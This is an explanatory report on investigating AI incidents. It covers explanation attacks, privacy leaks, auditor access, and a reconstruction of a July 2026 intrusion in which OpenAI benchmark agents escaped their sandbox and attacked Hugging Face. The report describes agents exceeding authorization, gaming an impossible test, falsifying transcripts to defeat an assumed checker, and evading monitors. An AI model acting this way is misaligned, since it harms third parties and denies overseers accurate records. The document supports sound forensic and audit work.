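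The insurer may not get the reasoning text. In 2025 OpenAI and Google returned summaries of their models' reasoning to customers, and Anthropic did the same for its Claude 4 models. Operators of open-weight models get the full text. Providers change these settings between model versions, so the insurer should record whether, on the day of the attack, its service returned the full text, a summary or nothing.

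A summary is even weaker evidence of what caused an answer than the reasoning text, because it can leave out the sentence that mattered. The final answer is weaker still. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. If the insurer keeps only the assistant's answers, it will usually lose any acknowledgement of what influenced them.

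Reasoning text is still worth keeping. Young cites Baker and colleagues' argument that it can help detect misbehaviour even when it doesn't exactly mirror the model's computation. If a document nobody suspected appears in the text, the investigator can rerun the request without it.

### Explanations built to look innocent

Explanations can be wrong by accident, but a company that supplies a model may also want them to be wrong, for example to hide unlawful discrimination.

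Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that this is possible with two widely used explanation methods. Both methods alter an input many times and use the changes in the model's answers to estimate how much each feature contributed. SHAP builds on the Shapley values described earlier.

Slack and colleagues built models that decided real cases entirely by race or gender, using data on 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. They report that the standard versions of LIME and SHAP didn't flag race or gender as important for any test case. Both methods test a model on altered inputs, which look different from real ones, so a model can behave fairly during the test and still discriminate against real people.

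*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack. Another approach is to make the altered inputs more realistic, so that a model is less able to recognise them. Neither gives an auditor a guarantee, since a supplier who knows the defence can adapt the model to it.

These were small models that worked on tables of data, but the weakness is relevant to language models too, because a deletion test also sends the model altered inputs. A dishonest host could treat a prompt with an obvious gap differently. Filling the gap and hiding the tests in normal traffic, as described earlier, make this harder. If the contractor that built the letter-sorting model is under suspicion, the insurer should run the tests on its own copy of the weights.

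An outside attacker can also try to influence the model's account, for example by using the hidden line in the repair bill to tell the assistant not to mention the bill in its reasoning. AISI found that recent models are better than older ones at leaving out specified content when told to, although they struggle to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

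### What an explanation can give away

An accurate explanation can reveal whose data the model learned from. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) studies membership inference, in which an attacker who already has a person's record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. If the model was trained on cancer patients, confirming that the record was included would reveal the person's diagnosis.

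The attack uses the gradient, an explanation that gives how much the output would change if each feature of the input changed slightly. Models tend to be more certain about records they trained on, so the values for those records are small and close together. The attacker calculates their spread:

spread = Σ (φᵢ − μ)²

Here φᵢ is the value for feature i and μ is the average of these values. An explanation of (0.1, −0.1, 0) has a spread of 0.02, while (2, −1, −1) has a spread of 6. An attacker who sets the threshold at 1 guesses that only the first record was in the training data.

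Half the records in each experiment came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Data | Model's accuracy on training data | On new data | Did the attack beat guessing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping histories | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 93% | 53% | No |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 97% | 29% | No |
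| Diabetes patients | 64% | 61% | No |
| Census incomes | 85% | 85% | No |

In both cases where the attack succeeded, the model had overfitted, meaning that it did much better on its training data than on new data. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of the field, lists overfitting as a main cause of such leaks. The photograph models had also overfitted, but the attack on them failed because the spread varied too much from one picture to the next.

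LIME explanations gave the attacker no advantage, but the evidence for this is limited. Shokri and colleagues tested LIME only on small samples of the first two datasets, and the gradient attack also failed on the shopping data at that sample size. They suspect that LIME leaks little because it relies on inputs unlike the training data, the property that Slack and colleagues exploited. *SoK* (2026), a later review, treats Shokri and colleagues' work as the foundational analysis of leaks through this kind of explanation.

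An explanation leaks data most directly when it consists of the training records that most influenced an answer. Shokri and colleagues could recover almost the entire training set of simple statistical models when the records had many features, and people from minorities were at particular risk. If the insurer explained a decision on one policyholder's letter by showing the most influential training letters, it would disclose other people's letters.

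Explanations can also expose the input. *DeepLeak* (2026) describes earlier research that reconstructed private inputs from their Shapley values on leading commercial machine-learning services. The insurer should therefore protect a file of Shapley values as carefully as the data used to compute them.

Model suppliers have a different worry, which is that explanations make a model easier to copy. Take a pricing model that charges 3 × claims + 2 × cars. Its gradient is (3, 2), so a single explanation reveals the whole formula. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, measured the effect on models that classify images:

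| Model | Queries with gradients | Queries without |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, handwritten digits | 1 | 784 |
| Small network, handwritten digits, 95% accuracy | 10 | 1,000 |
| Two larger networks, small photographs, 75% accuracy | About a tenth as many | – |

The advantage shrank from several hundred times to ten times as the models grew. All the models were tiny by current standards, so the numbers can't be assumed to apply to Claude or GPT-6, whose customers don't normally receive gradients. The figures from Shokri and colleagues have the same limitation.

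A detailed explanation can also help someone copy a language model, though the experiments above don't measure by how much. Davies and Bearman give two reasons for developers to withhold raw reasoning text: competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

### How much access an auditor needs

With ordinary access to Claude, the insurer can send prompts and read answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this is too little for a rigorous audit. They distinguish several levels of access:

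| Level | What the auditor can use | A question it could help the insurer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Does the lookup stop without the repair bill? |
| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as probabilities | How much less likely does the lookup become? |
| White-box | Weights, internal activity and further training | Does the model contain a hidden trigger? |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | Where did the trigger come from? |

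Casper and colleagues' main argument is that an auditor with only black-box access can miss a backdoor, because nobody can try every input. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to those and leave the flaw in place. The auditor also can't separate the model from the filters around it. Casper and colleagues consider many black-box explanations misleading, and cite Slack and colleagues as one reason. They concede that methods for reading a model's internal activity are still immature, so white-box access would improve the search for a backdoor's trigger but couldn't guarantee success.

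*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) views black-box access more favourably, calling it the necessary minimum because it provides concrete evidence about the audited system and is easy to repeat. The two positions are compatible. The insurer can test the repair bill with black-box access if the same model version is still running, but would need more access to investigate a backdoor.

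Providers object that deeper access could lead to leaks of weights and trade secrets. A leak could also harm the public by letting criminals use a model without its safeguards. Anthropic has warned that sharing details of a model's architecture carries a high risk of accidental leaks. In 2021, Google told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

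They propose ways to give auditors more access while the weights stay on the provider's servers:

- The auditor sends an analysis to the provider's machines and receives only the results.
- The auditor develops tests on a mock model, and the provider runs them on the real one.
- The auditor works in a secure room at the provider's site, much as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities.
- Contracts and laws punish auditors who leak information or hide a conflict of interest, as in financial auditing.

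Remote analysis is the hardest of these to design, because some results that look harmless would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. A secure room gives the auditor more freedom but costs more.

Supervised access has begun on a small scale. Davies and Bearman report that developers gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the raw reasoning text of internal models under agreed terms, and recommend such access only for qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers. An ordinary customer wouldn't qualify, so the insurer would need to use an independent examiner and secure the right to do so in its contract.

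### Comparing explanations across cloud services

A customer with black-box access can at least check whether explanations behave consistently. Wang, Liu and Huang (2024), in *An Open API Architecture to Discover the Trustworthy Explanation of Cloud AI Services*, did this for the image recognition services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The services don't reveal their models, so the researchers used a model of their own to identify the parts of each picture that mattered most. They masked the picture to emphasise those parts, sent both versions to each service and calculated how far its prediction moved:

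change = |prediction for masked picture − prediction for original| / prediction for original

If a service is 90% confident that the original picture shows a dog and 72% confident about the masked version, the relative change is 0.2. Comparing these changes across many pictures showed how stable the explanations were. Adding altered versions of pictures to the data improved the scores.

A stable explanation can still be wrong every time. The parts marked as important come from the researchers' model, and a cloud service may rely on something else, such as the background. The system's records are more useful to an investigator. They include the data, model, method and settings behind each explanation, so someone else can run it again. A court-appointed expert will want to repeat the insurer's deletion tests in the same way.

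### Ranking the evidence

When its evidence conflicts, the insurer can rank it in this order:

| Rank | Evidence | Example | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent records | The claims vendor's entry for query 20418, and the gateway's copy of the prompt | Gaps, or one party controlling every copy |
| 2 | Tested attributions | The lookup occurs in 45 of 50 runs with the bill and 2 of 50 without it | A different model version, or a test run by an interested party |
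| 3 | The model's own account | Reasoning text which states that the bill required the lookup | A summary in place of the full text, or no support from other evidence |

Records rank first as evidence because the model didn't write them and other companies hold copies. If the model's reasoning text includes a claim that policyholder 5519 asked for the lookup, but the recorded conversation contains no such request, the insurer should believe the record. But records can't establish why the model acted, so the best evidence of cause is a tested attribution. A stand-in model's ranking doesn't count as tested until the insurer has confirmed it on Claude.

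Someone also has to interpret the records correctly. In AISI's least protected simulated environment, a monitoring program that had access only to a model's actions missed 45% of escape attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. A complete log of an agent's actions can therefore contain an attack that its first reader overlooks, and the reasoning text may lead an investigator back to the right entry.

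The insurer should never decide a case, against the garage or in its favour, based only on the model's own explanation. Before running the deletion test, it should write down which result would clear the bill and give a dated copy to someone outside the company.

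## Reconstructing an attack: the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

A real attack in July 2026 raised many of the same difficulties as the invented leak at the insurer. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Some of the agents being tested escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. They worked partly from a container (an isolated space for running programs) that belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal.

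Hugging Face spent a week investigating an attacker it could not identify. OpenAI had records of the agents responsible but did not know that they had attacked Hugging Face.

### What Hugging Face could establish alone

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days after shutting out the intruding agents. The company's monitoring software, which uses language models to separate real warnings from routine noise, had flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face determined from its logs that an autonomous system of agents had taken thousands of actions and reached internal datasets and credentials.

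Hugging Face could not tell which model the agents used. It considered a hosted model whose user had bypassed the safeguards and an open-weight model without restrictions, but both guesses were wrong. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model, and OpenAI had left its usual cyber safeguards off for the test.

Hugging Face published a fuller account on 27 July, which *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length. The company's staff reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. Many of these took place outside Hugging Face, so its own logs could not have contained them. While stopping the attack, the staff had recovered some of the agents' logs from the Modal customer's container. They matched the commands in those logs with entries from Hugging Face's servers.

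noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts: 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. More than a quarter therefore date from before 11 July, when the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's production servers occurred. Without the container's logs, the company would have known little about how the attack began. The counts include only the actions that staff could recover, so the true total is unknown.

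The reconstruction let Hugging Face answer the question that mattered most to customers, whether the agents had reached customer data. It did not yet know on 16 July, but by 27 July it could report that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test, and had read some technical records of searches. OpenAI later added that the agents had run code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and had downloaded four private code repositories.

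Other companies held smaller pieces of the evidence. Modal confirmed that nobody had broken into its platform, so the damage there was limited to one customer's container. The agents had also left files in public repositories. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the security company HiddenLayer, draws on more than 500 of these files.

### What OpenAI knew before the attack

On 27 June, two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a network scan in its research systems. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation. The agents were using an internal server, meant to supply them with software packages, as a message board and a route to other systems. The staff on call advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test.

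On 5 July, after the agents' activity overloaded the server, responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Responders had identified the message board, an important piece of evidence, on 27 June, but OpenAI says its leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it.

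OpenAI disclosed nothing about the June alert at the time. It had no break-in at Hugging Face to report yet, although agents in an unrelated training run had used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials on 26 May. Letting the test continue was the more serious failure. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says the monitors it now runs on its models' reasoning text would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate comes from OpenAI's own review, and the independent investigators did not check it.

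| Date | What OpenAI knew | What Hugging Face knew |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents were misusing an internal server | Nothing |
| 5–6 July | Agents had taken control of that server | Nothing |
| 13 July | Nothing about the attack on Hugging Face | An intruder was in its systems |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face had announced an attack by unknown agents | Agents were responsible, but not whose |
| 19 July | Agents had broken into more of OpenAI's own systems | No change |
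| 20 July | Its agents were probably behind both attacks | The attacker was probably OpenAI's agents |

OpenAI's first alert came 23 days before the two companies connected their investigations. Hugging Face did not know who the attacker was for at least seven days. OpenAI took four days to link its agents to an attack that Hugging Face had publicly described as the work of agents.

### How the two investigations met

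A routine request to cancel credentials linked OpenAI's investigation to the attack on Hugging Face. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI's responders examined files that agents had stored in a user's account at an outside company, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1", and found Hugging Face credentials among them. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that it had already replaced two because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account in its own investigation.

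The first of the three matches was the weakest. It showed only that the cases might be related, because two unconnected thieves can find the same leaked credential. The server's name pointed to OpenAI in particular, and the shared account connected the stored files with the attack. The companies had to rely on matches like these because they had no common trace number to search for.

They could perhaps have made the connection sooner. OpenAI had already written to Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the attack affected its data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI.) Hugging Face's public notice did not include server or account names that other companies could look for in their logs. If Hugging Face had those names by then and had shared them, OpenAI might have recognised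 its own server and stopped the test before 19 July, when agents gained control of a group of its internal machines.

Victims often keep such details private to avoid helping the attacker. A company in Hugging Face's position could share the details confidentially with its main suppliers and customers and ask them to search their own logs.

### Why hosted models refused the attack logs

Hugging Face wanted language models to read the agents' log, which had more than 17,000 entries. It first tried leading commercial models through their makers' interfaces. The requests had to include large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked them. Hugging Face explains that the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. It did not name the models, but The Stack reports that they were American.

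A filter of this kind relies mainly on the text it receives. An attack command looks the same whether the sender wants to run it or understand it, and an attacker can easily claim to be an investigator. The provider would need to verify the customer's identity and purpose separately, and a company under attack may not have time to wait for that.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Staff used the model to help decode most of the agents' encrypted instructions, reconstruct the timeline and list the stolen credentials. Hugging Face estimates that this work took hours instead of days. Running the model locally also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company. Sending them to an outside provider would have been a concern even if the commercial models had answered the requests.

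Filters also blocked the independent investigators inside OpenAI from doing their analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, until OpenAI gave them access without the filters. A company under attack can't count on such an exception. Hugging Face advises companies to choose and test in advance a model they can run themselves. A smaller company like the insurer could instead ask its model provider to approve named investigators before an attack, and test the arrangement with an old attack log.

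### The records behind the independent study

In late July OpenAI agreed to an outside study of the agents' behaviour. Two investigators came from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of misaligned AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face had described the attacker as a single agent.

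The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript covered one agent's actions and its full reasoning text, and many were millions of tokens long.

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run, but no times for single actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example in a reply from a website, and assumed that the steps in between were evenly spaced:

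time of step k = a + (b − a) × k / n

Here a and b are two known times, and n is the number of steps between them. If an agent saw the time at 14:00 and again at 14:10, with 20 steps in between, the formula puts the fifth step at 14:02:30. The estimate is wrong if one of those steps took most of the ten minutes.

The investigators tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from neighbouring ones. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. The test over-represents stretches with many known times, so errors elsewhere may be larger. The estimates are good enough to show that the attack grew over an afternoon, but they can't establish which of two agents acted first when only seconds separate them. An investigator would need to find one agent's message in the other's transcript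 to establish that order.

### How 100 messages measured the missing evidence

An investigator who receives records from the company under investigation needs to know what is missing from them. The investigators could check the transcripts for gaps against the message board, because OpenAI had copied it separately. They drew 100 messages at random from 7 to 13 July, excluding file transfers, and had AI agents search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one.

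They found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, they could identify the agent or a program it had started, but not the action itself. Either the transcript broke off too early or a restart of the agent's container had erased part of the record. They could not trace the remaining message to any agent.

The investigators could trace 99 of the 100 messages to agents in the collection, so very few of the board's users were missing from it. But only 93 messages led to a recorded action, so Wijk and colleagues estimate that the records contain a bit over 90% of what agents did on the board. Because the sample was only 100 messages, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. A separate calculation suggested that restarts had erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity.

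The check had already shown that an earlier, smaller set of transcripts was incomplete. OpenAI had first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Of 15 sampled messages about the attack, the investigators could trace only three to an agent in that set. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and could trace 25% of them. It then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. Without the sampling, the published study might have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity.

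The method can still miss some agents. OpenAI selected the larger set by searching for the board's address, and the sampled messages came from the same board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would be absent from both. Agents also gained administrator rights over the server before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, so they could have deleted messages. The investigators found attempted deletions in the transcripts but no successful ones, and think deletions are unlikely to have changed the record much.

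### Transcripts that agents had falsified

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain tool calls that agents falsified. These calls show a command that did not run as recorded, or a result that the command did not produce. In one test, an agent's command should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST".

All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. The investigators can't rule out subtler ones, since a successful falsification would be hard to detect from the transcript alone. Their automated search also missed some known cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board, so the true share is probably above 7%.

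Tamper-evident storage would not have exposed these entries, because they were false when they were written. For an action against Hugging Face, an investigator could compare the transcript with Hugging Face's own server log, unless the agents had altered that too.

The two reports published on 26 August are hard to reconcile on this point. OpenAI states that it observed attempts to manipulate tool records, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. OpenAI may have been referring to different logs or to attempts during training, but it does not explain the difference, and the investigators had not seen its report before publication. Until OpenAI clarifies this, an auditor should not assume that its monitors receive an accurate record of every tool call.

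### What the reasoning text added

Hugging Face concluded from the agents' actions that they had broken in to steal the test's solutions. The investigators read the reasoning text and concluded instead that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the test's scoring program worked.

An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. It classed the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and the solutions or records for about 30%. Server logs can't separate these motives, because an agent would download the same files for either purpose. The motive matters for preventing a repeat, because if OpenAI only removed the solutions from Hugging Face, agents would still have a reason to look for the scorer.

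The reasoning text also helps explain why agents falsified their transcripts. Many had tasks that appear to be impossible. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents had found a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they assumed in their reasoning that a program would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way. They falsified the transcripts to get past this check, which OpenAI did not run.

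Agents also wrote that they were exceeding their instructions. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." An investigator with only server logs could not have ruled out that the agents had mistaken Hugging Face for part of the test. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

Reasoning text can leave out what influenced a model, as the earlier hint experiments show. In this case, the admissions in the reasoning text are more convincing because other agents' messages and the attack itself support them. The figures for motives are weaker evidence, since the investigators had no time to examine the classifications closely.

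### AI analysts and their mistakes

The investigators could not read all these transcripts, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the analysis. OpenAI provided the model access free, but it was worth about $400,000 over six days, or roughly $300 per transcript. Few victims could afford that at ordinary prices. A company can reduce the cost by reading a random sample first and sending only the relevant passages to a large model, but it may then miss rare events such as the falsified tool calls.

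The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, and some of their work was wrong. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the attacking agents' point of view. When an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, the first analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first might have overstated how concerning the behaviour was, partly because other agents had approved the action.

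Using GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis also created a conflict of interest, because it was one of the two models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied in its analysis but doubt they would have noticed if it had. They expect a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes, but no team could have read so much text in six days.

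The investigators could have had a second model, from another developer, repeat part of the work and then read the passages where the two disagreed. This comparison would miss errors that both models share, but a test with planted events, like the staged thefts suggested earlier for the insurer's logs, could reveal them.

### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents' reasoning was and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI chose the study period, 26 June to 13 July, and requested the question about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits and took no payment apart from the free model access. They could request data but not retrieve it themselves, and they could not question the main model because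 OpenAI had restricted access to it after the attack.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the reasoning text, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They could also state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions without an explanation in the text, and they wrote that it had not.

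Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an "excellent precedent". OpenAI let them in while its own investigation was under way, gave them over a thousand transcripts with nothing removed, and made nine researchers available for questions. It had planned a single two-day visit but invited them back twice when they reported gaps in the data. They did not discover until the third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying tool calls.

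One serious objection to these terms is that six days was too short. The investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis from several of their own searches, including one on how agents evaded security checks. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the investigators would have had to publish without the larger set of transcripts.

The scope also excluded much of what a victim would want to know. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the attack, its planned repairs or the extent of the damage. They did not study the earlier incidents in training or the break-in at OpenAI after 13 July. Their report therefore can't establish whether OpenAI should have stopped the test on 27 June, and the public has only OpenAI's account on that question.

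The right to redact is harder to judge. A company has good reason to withhold security details and trade secrets, and the investigators marked many of the cuts. But readers have to trust the investigators about how much the missing material matters, and OpenAI also suggested changes to emphasis and tone. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction.

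All of this depended on OpenAI's consent, because the investigators could only request records. A prosecutor or court could demand them, whether or not a charge against OpenAI would succeed. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July. Schneier asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI under the US law against computer intrusion, and compares the case to the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped onto the early internet in 1988.

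A customer negotiating for an independent examiner could copy several features of this study, especially the random check for missing records and the public statement about redactions. It should also insist that the victim can add questions, including ones about what the provider's staff knew and did.
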